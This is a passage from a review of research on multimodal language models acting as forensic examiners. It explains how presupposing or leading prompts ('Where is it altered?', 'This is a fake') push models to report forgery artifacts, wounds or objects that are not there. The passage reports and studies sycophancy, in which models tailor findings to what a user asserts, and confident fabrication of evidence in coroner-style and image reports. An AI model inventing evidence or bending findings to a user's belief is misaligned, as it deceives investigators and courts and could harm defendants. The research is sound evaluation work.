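# Leading prompts and invented evidence when language models examine forensic material

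## What does a language model do when it acts as a forensic examiner?

Forensic examination is the analysis of physical or digital traces to establish facts for an investigation or a court. Examiners compare fingerprints, interpret wounds, read crime scenes and decide whether a photograph has been doctored. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now attempt some of this work because many of them are multimodal, meaning that they take images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text and answer in text. When asked for the signs of forgery in a photograph, such a model will produce an expert-sounding list within seconds. It may do so even if the photograph is genuine, citing signs such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or a smudged edge along a sleeve.

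Using chatbots this way is a recent idea. Dinis-Oliveira and Azevedo (2023), in *ChatGPT in forensic sciences*, found AI almost absent from the field. They imagined virtual assistants that would help lawyers, judges and victims with forensic data, and they warned that false output could be dangerous if qualified experts missed it.

### From image and prompt to text

A multimodal model of the common design joins a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers, to a language model. In early versions, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, describe them, a lightweight module between the two converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. The language model then works on one long sequence that holds both the image, in numerical form, and the words of the prompt. From that sequence it computes a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment)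 that could come next, selects one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. In symbols, each new word y_t comes from a distribution

P(y_t | v, x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where v stands for the image, x for the prompt, and y_1 to y_{t−1} for the words of the answer so far.

The prompt, x, matters a good deal in forensic use. The encoder usually processes the image without regard to the prompt, but its output is a set of numbers that nobody can read as a finding. Every sentence of the answer depends on both the image and the prompt, even one that seems only to describe the image. The answer also depends on its own earlier words. Once the model has written that a seam runs along the collar, that statement is part of the input for everything that follows.

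### The tasks, and two studies of them

Researchers have tried using language models for several forensic tasks, including judging whether a picture is fake. In *ForgeryVCR* (2026), a model receives a photograph and maps that forensic software computes from it, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict and the location of any forgery. *Scout* (2025) uses multimodal models to sort seized material. The models describe each image, report whether anything in it relates to the case, and flag videos "based on the investigation context". *VeriScene* (2026) combines crime scene photographs with witness statements into a re-enactment video. Its developers offer the video as an aid to the primary evidence, never a substitute for it. Much of the work still involves text alone. In *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey systems that sort emails,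 chat logs and financial records and link the people, addresses and payments in them.

In a small pilot study, *AI as a decision support tool in forensic image analysis*, Farber (2025) collected 30 crime scene photographs from the internet and slightly recoloured them so that language models could not recall them from training. In April 2024, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Gemini each analysed all 30 under prompts that told them to work as forensic investigators. Ten retired Israel Police specialists then scored the reports from 1 to 10. Overall reliability averaged 7.4. In the main table, accuracy of observation averaged highest, at 7.6, and identification of evidence lowest, at 7.1, though the article's text gives these averages as 7.8 and 7.3. The models took under two minutes per image, compared with about 42 minutes for the human experts.

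This design could have caught invented evidence only by luck. Each rater could compare the report with the photograph, and an obvious invention, such as a knife on an empty table, would presumably have lowered the score. But Farber sorted the errors into misidentified objects (32%), missed evidence (30%), unfounded conclusions (24%) and wrong distances or sizes (14%). An invented bloodstain has no category of its own and could have been counted as a misidentified object or an unfounded conclusion. The percentages are also shares of all errors, so they do not give a rate per report. A more serious limitation is that every image showed a crime scene. Invention would be easiest to see if a model were asked to analyse an ordinary untidy room as an investigator, and no model was given that test. One expert praised the reports for "details that I did not notice at first glance". That may well reflect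 sharp observation, but with only a photograph from the internet to check against, and no case file, a subtle invention could have earned the same praise.

Inventions are easier to catch in cause-of-death cases, because a written record exists. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, took 118 real cases from an official Chinese case library, removed the experts' analysis and conclusions, and translated the rest into English. In June 2025 they gave each file, as text only, to four models (GPT-4o, OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) with the same prompt, which began "You are an experienced medical examiner" and asked for a formal coroner's report. Two senior forensic pathologists graded the reports and, in a separate pass, coded them for six kinds of error. One was fabricated information, meaning details that the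 file did not contain. Their example is a report that discusses toxicological testing that the case material never mentions.

Among the four main models, the pathologists found fabrication in between 10.6% of reports (o3) and 17.7% (DeepSeek-R1). A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, fabricated details in 7 of 30 reports, or 23.3%. The published counts and percentages for the four main models are inconsistent with a total of 118 cases. For example, o3's nine reports with fabrication would be 10.6% of about 85 reports. If the total was 118, the four models' rates would range from roughly 8% to 13%. Either way, the models regularly invented details when nobody was trying to mislead them.

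This design caught invented evidence, but it could not show what part the prompt's wording played, because the wording never changed. The prompt assumed nothing false, since every file concerned a death that had a cause. The requested format may still have had an effect. A formal coroner's report commonly has a place for toxicology, and a model filling in the form might fill that in too. Fu and colleagues list the effect of different prompts on hallucination rates as a question for later research.

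### One photograph, four wordings

The linguistic concept of presupposition helps explain what a change of wording does. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. The standard test is to negate the sentence and see what it still takes for granted. "The seam is not visible" denies what "The seam is visible" asserts, but both take for granted that there is a seam. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), presuppositions typically also survive in questions and after "maybe". Ordinary words such as "the", "know" and "stop" introduce them.

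A model might receive four requests about the same authentic image, meaning one known to be neither generated nor manipulated. In the last request, "artifact" means a trace that points to generation or manipulation, such as a malformed hand or an inconsistent shadow.

| Wording | What it assumes or claims about the photograph | Accurate reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this image altered?" | Nothing about alteration | "No" |
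| "If it is altered, where?" | Nothing; alteration is only a condition | "It is not altered", which denies the condition |
| "Where is it altered?" | Presupposes an alteration | "It is not altered", which rejects the question |
| "This is a fake; list the artifacts." | Claims that it is a fake and presupposes artifacts | A denial of the claim, and no list |

This photograph is unaltered, so the accurate reply to "Is this image altered?" is "No", one of the two answers the question offers. "Where is it altered?" presupposes that the image was altered. *Questions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a definition from the logicians Belnap and Steel, under which a question presupposes a statement if that statement must be true for the question to have a true answer. Since nobody altered the photograph, "in the sky" is false, as is any other location. The accurate reply is a corrective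 answer, which denies the presupposition. Most theorists do not count that as a direct answer, so a model that has learned to answer the question put to it has to correct the question instead.

The "if" in the second wording removes this difficulty. "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" does not presuppose a knave, because the first clause makes his existence a condition. In the same way, "If it is altered, where?" does not presuppose an alteration. It still isn't quite as open as a yes-or-no question. Replying that the material isn't altered ends the matter, but not in the way the asker had in mind, so there is still slight pressure to name a place.

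In the fourth wording, "This is a fake" is an explicit claim that a reader can dispute, while "the artifacts" presupposes that artifacts exist. The wording therefore pressures the model in two ways at once, and one cannot tell from the reply which of them had the effect. A role instruction such as "You are a forensic examiner" can precede any of the four wordings. It makes no claim about the photograph that a reader could dispute, but it may raise the expectation of a finding, since examiners mostly receive material that somebody already suspects.

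"Where is it altered?" and "This is a fake; list the artifacts" are leading prompts because their wording suggests the expected finding, whatever the photograph shows. A prompt contains a false premise when it presupposes something untrue about the material being examined, so "Where is it altered?" contains one only if the image is authentic. The person asking usually doesn't know whether it is, which is why they ask.

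### Invented evidence, hallucination and sycophancy

Hallucination is the broadest term for what can go wrong. In *From Description to Diagnostics*, Sessa, Guardo and colleagues (2025) use it for output that a model states confidently but that is factually wrong or unsupported by the input. This includes both misremembered dates and misread wounds. Researchers who study multimodal models use a narrower term, object hallucination, for descriptions of objects that are not in the image.

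Confabulated evidence is a specific, confidently stated observation that the material does not support. The cause-of-death study contains both this error and a related one, the misinterpretation of real evidence. A report that discusses toxicology results absent from the file contains confabulated evidence. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook abrasions on a dead person's thighs, knees and elbow for scald burns from hot water, which the tissue findings in the file ruled out. The two errors might do equal damage to a defendant, but a reviewer can find confabulated evidence by looking for its source in the file, while spotting a misinterpretation like this one requires knowledge of pathology.

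A model can correctly call an image forged but invent the evidence, such as a crooked shadow that isn't there. *ForgeryVCR* therefore also evaluates the reasoning, using a second multimodal model to compare the written observations with the photograph and the forensic maps. This model flags the text if the observations about either are unsupported or if the reasoning contradicts the verdict. The weakness of this check is that the second model processes images in the same kind of way as the system it checks.

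Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or seems to want, at the expense of accuracy. It may result in confabulated evidence, such as when a model invents an artifact for a user who is sure the picture is fake. A sycophantic model may also drop a correct finding because the user objects, which involves no confabulation. Confabulation can also occur when the user has expressed no view, as in the cause-of-death study, where the prompt contained no hint of a favoured conclusion. One invented artifact in one reply therefore cannot show whether the model was yielding to the user. Testing for that requires changing the wording of the prompt, keeping the image fixed and comparing the replies.

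### The barn that was not there

Psychologists ran that kind of comparison on people half a century ago. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes an experiment in which 150 students watched a short videotape of a car accident and then answered ten questions. For half of them, one question was how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, though the tape showed no barn. The other half got the same question without the barn. A week later, all of them answered the question "Did you see a barn?", and 17.3% of the first group said yes, compared with 2.7% of the second.

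To test whether the mere mention of a barn could have been enough, Loftus showed another 150 students a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another group answered questions that presupposed those things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A control group answered only filler questions. A week later, when asked directly about the five absent things, the presupposition group answered "yes" 29.2% of the time, the direct-question group 15.6% and the control group 8.4%. The difference between the direct-question and control groups was not statistically significant, but with only 50 people in each group, the test could have missed a modest effect of mention alone. Presupposing questions clearly led to more false "yes" answers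 than direct ones.

In the same paper, a leading question also increased correct reports. Students watched a film in which a car ran a stop sign, and 53% of those whose first question presupposed the sign later reported seeing it, compared with 35% of the others. Removing leading wording from an examination may therefore eliminate some real observations along with the invented ones.

Wang and colleagues compare these experiments to the behaviour of multimodal models, which can also give a concrete answer about an object that a question wrongly assumes is there. The behaviour is similar, but Loftus's witnesses answered from memory a week after the leading question, and she explained the effect by changes in what they remembered, whereas a model has the image among its inputs while it writes.

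### Counting false alarms

The false-alarm rate of an examiner, human or machine, is the share of authentic items that the examiner reports as manipulated. Specificity is one minus that rate. If a model reports manipulation in 30 of 200 authentic photographs, its false-alarm rate is 15% and its specificity is 85%. When the request is not a yes-or-no question, as in "Where is it altered?", a reply that names a place counts as a report of manipulation. A test that contains only forgeries cannot measure either figure. A model that called every picture a fake would get a perfect score on it, even though its false-alarm rate on authentic pictures would be 100%.

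Sessa and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 on photographs of gunshot injuries. They also included 40 photographs of intact skin and asked of each, "Is there an injury in this photo?" The model answered correctly for 88% of the intact-skin photographs. Most of its other answers were uncertain, and the researchers scored these as partially correct. The share of uncertain answers later fell by ten percentage points, so it must have been at least 10% at the start. The false-alarm rate was therefore no more than about 2% if only outright reports of an injury count, or 12% if uncertain answers count too. Correct answers rose to 95% in a second round, but by then the researchers had labelled the photographs for the model as skin without injury.

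For the wound photographs, the researchers instead asked the model for a description from a medico-legal point of view. They never showed it clean skin and asked it to describe the entrance wound, so the 88% applies only to a neutral question.

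## How often do models accept what a question takes for granted?

Several research groups have run the comparison that the gunshot study lacked, using pictures of everyday scenes instead of wounds. It is easy to establish whether a street scene contains a chair, so a model that gives the colour of a chair that is not there has made an error. Researchers can also ask about the same photograph in different ways to check whether the model was able to detect that there was no chair.

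### Objects that fit the scene but are not in it

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduced HalluScope, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) with two sets of 3,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Each photograph comes with four questions. The table shows the paper's example, a baseball game with no baseball cap in it, and the percentage of correct answers from three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An answer to the last question counts as correct if it rejects the assumption that there is a cap.

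| The question concerns | Example | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object in the picture | "Does the image contain a baseball bat?" | 94.9 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| An unrelated absent object | "Is a statue present in the image?" | 89.2 | 96.6 | 95.2 |
| A plausible absent object | "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" | 58.5 | 85.3 | 80.7 |
| A detail of the plausible absent object | "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" | 5.9 | 58.0 | 64.4 |

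The statue is easy to rule out because it has nothing to do with baseball. To find harder cases like the cap automatically, the researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two objects appear together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Here P(a) is the share of photographs that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. Suppose that caps appear in 5% of photographs and bats in 2%. If the two were unrelated, 0.1% of photographs would show both. If 1% do, that is ten times as many, so the PMI is log 10. For each object missing from a photograph, the researchers added up its PMI with every object present, counting negative values as zero. They then chose the highest-scoring object whose absence they could confirm. An object detector confirmed most absences, and Qwen2-VL-7B decided the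 unclear cases. Qwen2-VL-7B was also one of the models tested, so its role in determining the correct answers may have inflated its scores on the yes-or-no questions.

All three models did well on the bat and the statue, so poor visual recognition explains little of the errors that follow. LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023, did only slightly better than chance on plausible absent objects and almost never rejected a presupposition. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly denied the plausible object in 85% of cases but rejected the presupposition in only 58%. So in at least 27% of cases, it denied the object when asked directly but accepted it when the question took it for granted.

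The presupposition may not explain the whole gap, because the answer format also differed. The yes-or-no questions ended with an instruction to answer only yes or no, while the question about the logo was open. The scoring was generous to the models, though. GPT-5-mini, which graded the answers, had instructions to treat ambiguous replies as not asserting that the object was present, so a vague answer counted as a rejection.

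Qwen3-VL, a newer model in the same family as Qwen2-VL-7B, did better, rejecting 81.6% of the presuppositions. Khayatan and colleagues reached about the same level by retraining Qwen2-VL-7B with their own method, HalluVL-DPO.

### A newspaper and a missing magazine

An absent object can also mislead a model by resembling something in the picture. For PVFH-Bench (the letters stand for "premise-induced visual fixation hallucination"), Wang and colleagues took 258 COCO photographs. They had a multimodal model, Qwen3.5-Plus, pick out one visible object in each and name a lookalike that was absent. In a photograph of a person holding a newspaper, the lookalike is a magazine. Ten models, none of them in reasoning mode, then answered four questions about each photograph:

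- whether the newspaper is in the image (97.4% correct on average)
- whether the magazine is in the image (77.8%)
- where an unrelated absent object is, such as a television (72.8%)
- where the magazine is, as in "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" (43.5%)

For the two "where" questions, the correct answer is that the object isn't there.

Accuracy fell 29 points when the magazine replaced the television, even though the type of question stayed the same, so resemblance clearly matters. The effect of the presupposition is harder to isolate. Accuracy was 34 points lower when models were asked where the magazine was than when they were asked whether there was one, but the "where" question also offers two answers, both wrong. The benchmark also has no question about whether the television is in the image. HalluScope has that kind of question about the statue, but none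 that presupposes the statue is there. Neither benchmark alone can show how much a presupposition lowers accuracy when the object neither fits the scene nor resembles anything in it.

Models varied widely around these averages. On the question about the magazine's position, Qwen3.5-Plus got 74.8% right and Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, got 1.9%. Yet Gemma-3-4B recognised 96.5% of the objects that were really there.

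Wang and colleagues tested five of the ten models in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The models' average accuracy on the magazine's position fell from 60.9% to 40.2%, and Qwen3.5-Plus dropped from 74.8% to 36.8%. When asked only whether the magazine was in the image, the same five models did slightly better with reasoning (81.2%, up from 79.3%), so they had not become worse at telling newspapers from magazines. In reasoning mode, more than two thirds of the errors about the magazine's position came from photographs for which the same model had correctly said there was no magazine when asked directly. Two of the five comparisons set a standard model against a separately trained reasoning version, so the training may account for part of the difference there. But accuracy also dropped in the three models that can switch reasoning on and off.

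Newer models show a similar pattern on BullshitBench, a test made of nonsensical questions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of them, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation for reasoning, pushed back on about 35%. Anthropic's Claude models did best.

Some of these answers are hard to grade. One of the ten models in PVFH-Bench, Seed-2.0-Lite, often corrected the question but still gave a position, either for a similar object that was visible or, hypothetically, for the absent one. The original grader, Qwen3.5-Flash, marked 68.6% of its answers about the magazine's position as correct. A second grader, GPT-5.4-mini, was stricter about these mixed answers and accepted only 54.3%. The ten-model average barely changed under the second grader, at 42.4%, and people who checked 50 answers agreed with the original grader 92% of the time. A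 mixed answer could do real harm in a forensic report, because a hurried reader may notice the location and miss the correction.

### Does a forceful prompt make it worse?

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if a prompt insists on something rather than presupposing it politely. They created Ghost-100, a set of 600 computer-generated pictures in which the requested detail is deliberately missing or unreadable, such as the name on a blurred badge or the time on a clock without hands. They gave three open-weight models (MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) five versions of each request, and people judged whether the answers contained invented details.

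The level 1 prompt is "Is the name clearly visible in this image? Answer Yes or No." Level 2 politely asks the model to try to transcribe "the name printed on the badge". Level 3 drops the politeness, level 4 makes the transcription a requirement, and level 5 demands the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". All three models invented answers far more often at level 2 than at level 1. Above level 2, more forceful prompts did not reliably increase the rate of invention, and each model's rate fell at some higher level. One model answered "No" at level 1 but read the same illegible badge as "NATL GEOGRAPHIC" at level 3 and "NATURAL" at level 4.

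At level 1, the model is asked whether there is a readable name, while the level 2 prompt assumes there is one. The task therefore changes between these levels, although the researchers describe all five as steps in pressure on the same task. The sharp rise occurs at level 2, where the false premise first appears and the request is still polite, so harshness can hardly explain it. The answer format also changes at level 2, so the premise may not account for the whole rise.

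*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of the study, which tested nine open-weight models on 800 pictures and used fixed rules instead of human judges. Between levels 1 and 5, the rate of invention rose from 23% to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 39% to 64% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. InternVL2.5-8B's rate stayed at about 14% throughout. Gemma-4-E4B's rate rose from 1.5% at level 1 to 13.5% at level 3, then fell to almost zero at level 5.

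These rates are rough. An automated check found that only 717 of the 800 pictures clearly met the design, so some answers counted as inventions may be correct readings. The published averages also conflict for several models. For example, DeepSeek-VL-7B's average is 52.2% in a table and 61.8% in the text.

The new pictures in this version lack an object that the scene suggests, such as chalk near a board, and even the stronger prompts don't presuppose that the object is there. At level 3, the model must scan for any chalk, including small, blurred or partly hidden traces. Level 4 adds "When uncertain, err on the side of PRESENT", which changes the standard of proof as well as the tone. In one published example, a model reported no chalk at levels 1 and 2, but at level 3 it reported "faint, blurred chalk markings" across a whiteboard, with a stated confidence of 95. The instruction to search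 thoroughly was apparently enough to change its answer.

### Ordinary pictures described as illusions

A prompt may also state what kind of picture the model is looking at, as "This is a fake" does. The closest test with ordinary pictures involves optical illusions. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten famous illusions so that nothing deceptive remained. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In Ullman's version, one line really is much longer.

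The three strongest of eight models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro) treated most of the altered pictures as illusions when asked a plain question, such as which line is longer. When Ullman put the words "In the following visual illusion" before the question, these three models treated all or nearly all of the altered pictures as illusions. The five weaker models changed little, but they had performed poorly to begin with. Ten altered pictures are enough to show that the error exists but not how common it is, and the models are now two years old.

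In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, in October 2026. The 300 new drawings covered 25 illusions and included control versions without the elements that cause the illusion. Some controls contained a real difference of 10%, such as one line longer than the other. When asked neutrally, the models identified the larger side in from 77% of answers (Haiku without reasoning) to 100% (both models with reasoning), so they did not repeat the earlier models' mistake of treating real differences as illusory.

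For five other figures, however, the models gave the illusion answer to the control drawings at least 90% of the time. One was the Kanizsa triangle, in which notched discs create the impression of a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the impression, and the models still reported a triangle. The neutral question did not say that the picture was an illusion, so the figure's familiar look seems to have been enough to produce the answer.

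Watanabe also tested a false claim by telling Sonnet that one of two equal lines was slightly longer before asking which looked longer. Excluding replies of "same", which would have been correct, Sonnet chose the line named in the claim 84% of the time. When the drawing contained an illusion that made the other line look longer, Sonnet's answers mostly followed the illusion. The false claim had the most influence when the picture gave no reason to prefer either line. A model may be in a similar position when a user asserts that an authentic photograph is fake.

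When the question was "Which line is actually longer?" instead of which looks longer, illusion answers fell below 1% for Sonnet and to between 3% and 13% for Haiku. When the question was about appearance, the models gave the illusion answer in 71% to 89% of cases, even after the prompt had told them the truth. Those answers aren't strictly errors, since the lines do look unequal to people. But the difference suggests that asking a model what looks suspicious in a photograph could produce a different list from asking what is wrong with it.

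### Answers about images that nobody supplied

The question "What is the license plate number shown?" assumes that there is an image and that it shows a plate. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions like this to leading commercial models without attaching any images. The question set, Phantom-0, spans 20 categories, from chest X-rays to handwritten notes. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On average, they gave confident answers about the missing images more than 60% of the time, which the researchers call the mirage effect. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342", and a crowd of exactly 98 people.

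The researchers then added a common evaluation instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." For most models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100%. The instruction presupposes that there is visual evidence, and here there was none. A developer might well include the same sentence to stop a model from inventing things.

GPT-5 graded the replies, counting each one that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. The models received the questions through programming interfaces, which businesses use to build models into their own software. In ordinary chat applications, the models noticed the missing image more often, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

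The invented findings tended to be alarming. In one test, the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached and asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose it. Across five types of medical image, with 200 runs for each, the model diagnosed diseases more often overall than it reported normal results, and heart attacks and melanomas were among its most common diagnoses.

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions whose images they had removed. In "mirage mode", the prompt gave no hint that anything was missing. In "guess mode", the prompt said that the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three sets of questions, even though the model had the same questions and answer options in both modes. The researchers infer that in mirage mode the model constructs a plausible image from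 the wording of the question, and in doing so picks up on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing.

That is a lot to infer from one model, especially since the guess instruction also asked for a written reason, which could itself have affected accuracy. Telling GPT-5.1 plainly that the image was missing changed its answers, so a safer conclusion is that the model could take that fact into account. When it wasn't told, it tended to answer as if the image were there.

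GPT-5.1 also got many answers right without the images. On one medical set, MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 44% without them and 65.5% with them, while guessing at random among the five options would score 20%. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) similarly argues that even when a model receives an image, its answer alone does not show whether it relied on the image. To find out, one has to compare that answer with the one the model gives when the image is missing.

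In practice, a wrong file is probably more common than a missing one. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each of 1,000 questions with a black image, a wrong image of the right kind (such as a different chest X-ray) and an unrelated image. Before any retraining, ten models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, gave answers that the image could not support in 45% to 88% of these cases.

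### From missing magazines to missing forgeries

None of these tests covers forgery. A person can confirm that a photograph contains no magazine by looking at it, but cannot rule out editing that way, so a forensic test needs pictures whose history is known. The models in HalluScope and PVFH-Bench also recognised ordinary objects very well, so their errors can be attributed to the question. If a model cannot tell authentic photographs from forged ones, it has no sound judgment for a leading prompt to override. The prompt might then have a larger effect than it does with magazines, or it might only replace one unreliable answer with another.

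Authentic photographs often contain blocky compression patterns, soft edges and odd reflections that can resemble signs of tampering. The result for the newspaper and the magazine suggests that a question that assumes tampering would mislead models most when they examine such pictures. But PVFH-Bench covers only everyday objects and their positions, and Wang and colleagues note that other kinds of image may produce other forms of the error.

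The percentages don't carry over either, since they vary widely even between tests of the same kind. When Khayatan and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B, it rejected 58% of the false presuppositions on HalluScope but only 19% on CP-Bench, an older set of 1,500 questions containing presuppositions. Most of the other models in these studies are also small or have since been replaced. The newest ones, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, gave one-word answers about drawings, which is a very different task from writing a report on a photograph.

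CP-Bench also contains questions whose presuppositions are true, and Qwen2-VL-7B failed to accept about 12% of those presuppositions. In HalluScope and PVFH-Bench, all the questions with presuppositions have false ones, so a model that rejected every premise would get a perfect score on them. Such a model would be useless to an examiner, because an examiner's suspicion that an image is forged will sometimes be right.

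## Do models report forgery artifacts in images that have none?

Most current models correctly answer no when asked whether a real photograph contains a visible sign of AI generation, but many of them still point to one when asked where it is. The clearest evidence comes from *SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which put both kinds of question to 20 multimodal models and tested the commercial ones in April 2026.

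### Four questions about each picture

SALART-VQA has 950 images and 3,681 multiple-choice questions. Half of the images are AI-generated and contain one conspicuous defect, such as a hand with an extra finger. The researchers found most of these by searching about 13,000 generated pictures. They made another 119 by having an image generator redraw a hand, foot or face until a defect appeared.

The other half are controls. Of these, 356 are real photographs from COCO, the collection used in the tests with everyday objects, matched to the defective images by content. The remaining 119 are the generated pictures before redrawing introduced the defect.

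The questions about each picture are:

1. Does it contain at least one salient artifact, meaning an obvious abnormality?
2. Which of four named parts of the picture has the artifact?
3. Which of four boxes drawn on the picture contains it?
4. Which of four descriptions of a defect is correct?

The first is a yes-or-no question, and the other three have "none of these" as a fifth option. The researchers skipped the first question for the 119 generated controls, which could have minor flaws. They asked the model each question separately, so no answer could influence the next. For a real photograph, the correct answers are "no" to the first question and "none of these" to the other three. Human raters got all four right on 99.5% of the real photographs, and random guessing would do so on 0.4%.

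Taken alone, the second question, about which part "best captures the most salient artifact", presupposes that there is an artifact. But the prompt also includes a warning that the image may be a real photograph and an instruction to choose "none" if it is. The full prompt resembles "If it is altered, where?" more than "Where is it altered?"

### Saying no, then pointing to a place

The table gives percentages for six of the 20 models. The last column is the share of real photographs for which the model said there was no salient artifact but picked one out in answer to at least one other question. It can be calculated from the two columns before it.

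| Model | Reports an artifact in defective images | Reports none in real photographs | All four answers right on real photographs | Says "no" but picks one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 50.3 | 7.9 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4 | 93.3 | 16.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.3 | 68.3 | 3.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 18.3 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 3.7 |
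| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 4.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best detector of the 20 on the yes-or-no question alone. It detected 83% of the defective images, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. Yet on 77% of the real photographs, it both answered that there was no artifact and pointed to one. Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct did this on every photograph it had judged free of artifacts. Nine of the 20 models contradicted themselves this way on more than half of the real photographs.

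Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 almost never reported forgery artifacts in real photographs. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 can recognize an authentic image, because it also reported no artifact in 95% of the images with conspicuous defects. Opus caught nearly half of the defective images, so its record on real photographs is more impressive.

Opus did worse on the generated controls, answering "none" to all three questions for just one of the 119 pictures. For the rest, it chose at least one part, box or description, although none of the options was correct. Since the prompt says to answer "none" if the image is real, Opus may have done well on photographs by recognising them as photographs, without checking the suggested defects. When it judged a picture to be generated, it seems to have assumed there was a defect and picked one. If so, a user who tells the model that a photograph is fake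 might override its judgment that the photograph is real and lead it to report defects that aren't there.

Reasoning had no consistent effect. In the 8B and 235B sizes of Qwen3-VL, the standard version got all four answers right on more than 90% of real photographs, and the reasoning version did so on fewer than 40%. In the 30B size, the standard version did so on none and the reasoning version on 57%.

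Correct verdicts often came with wrong evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised nearly every defective image, but it answered all four questions correctly for only 53% of them. An examiner who checked only the verdicts would miss the errors on the other images.

### What the gap does and doesn't measure

Scoring partly explains the gap between the yes-or-no answers and the full set of four, because one wrong answer in three questions is enough to fail a photograph. Flash Lite scored 16%, but it could have answered up to 72% of the individual questions correctly. Even then, it would have pointed to a nonexistent artifact in at least 28% of its answers.

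The questions also set different standards. The first is about an obvious abnormality and warns against answering "yes" because an image looks slightly imperfect, while the second allows any part with "a visible artifact". A model could answer "no" to the first and choose a minor defect in the second without contradicting itself. Choosing a defect in a real photograph is still an error, since the prompt says to treat real photographs as free of artifacts, but the error may come from the lower threshold rather than from the assumption in the question.

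The multiple-choice format could have led models to report more false artifacts or fewer. The annotators wrote the wrong options to be plausible, so a model might accept "the water spray appears as a solid, unnatural shape" without ever having come up with it. But "none" was always an option, and the prompt explained when to use it, whereas someone who writes "This is a fake; list the artifacts" doesn't offer that choice. As in HalluScope, the answer format changed along with the question, so the results show that the type of question matters a great deal, but not how much of the effect is due to wording.

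### Detectors that always find something

Some specialised detectors report artifacts in real photographs even without a leading prompt. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced X-AIGD, a benchmark that pairs real photographs with pictures from 13 image generators, and used it to test three open-source multimodal systems trained to detect forgeries.

One of them, LEGION, marked a suspicious region and described at least one artifact in every image, including all the real ones, for a false-alarm rate of 100%. It described hands that were not in the picture and called legible text distorted. LEGION's developers had trained it only on fakes, so its training data included no images for which the right response was to report nothing. In effect, this training built in the same assumption as a leading question, that there is an artifact to find.

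The other two give a verdict as well as an explanation. FakeVLM detected 98.9% of the fakes but also called 56.3% of the real photographs fake. FakeReasoning called fewer real photographs fake (18.8%) but missed 60.3% of the fakes. Xiao and colleagues found that both often used stock phrases, such as "overly smooth" or "inconsistent light source", whether or not they fitted the image. When FakeVLM correctly identified a generated picture of a woman in a café, it reported no obvious artifacts and instead cited "underlying characteristic inconsistencies", which nobody could check against the picture. The training of some newer detectors is meant to tie their explanations to visible evidence.

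A detector that is biased towards calling images forged can also score high accuracy if most of the test images are forged. In *AEGIS*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,795 authentic images from scientific papers and 8,210 AI-generated or AI-edited ones. The most accurate specialist detector they tested, AIDE, scored 79.5%. But 82.1% of the collection is forged, so a program that called every image forged would have scored higher.

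The benchmark's other main measure, F1, shows what went wrong. For a given class, such as "authentic", F1 combines precision (P), the share of images labelled authentic that really are, with recall (R), the share of authentic images that receive the label:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

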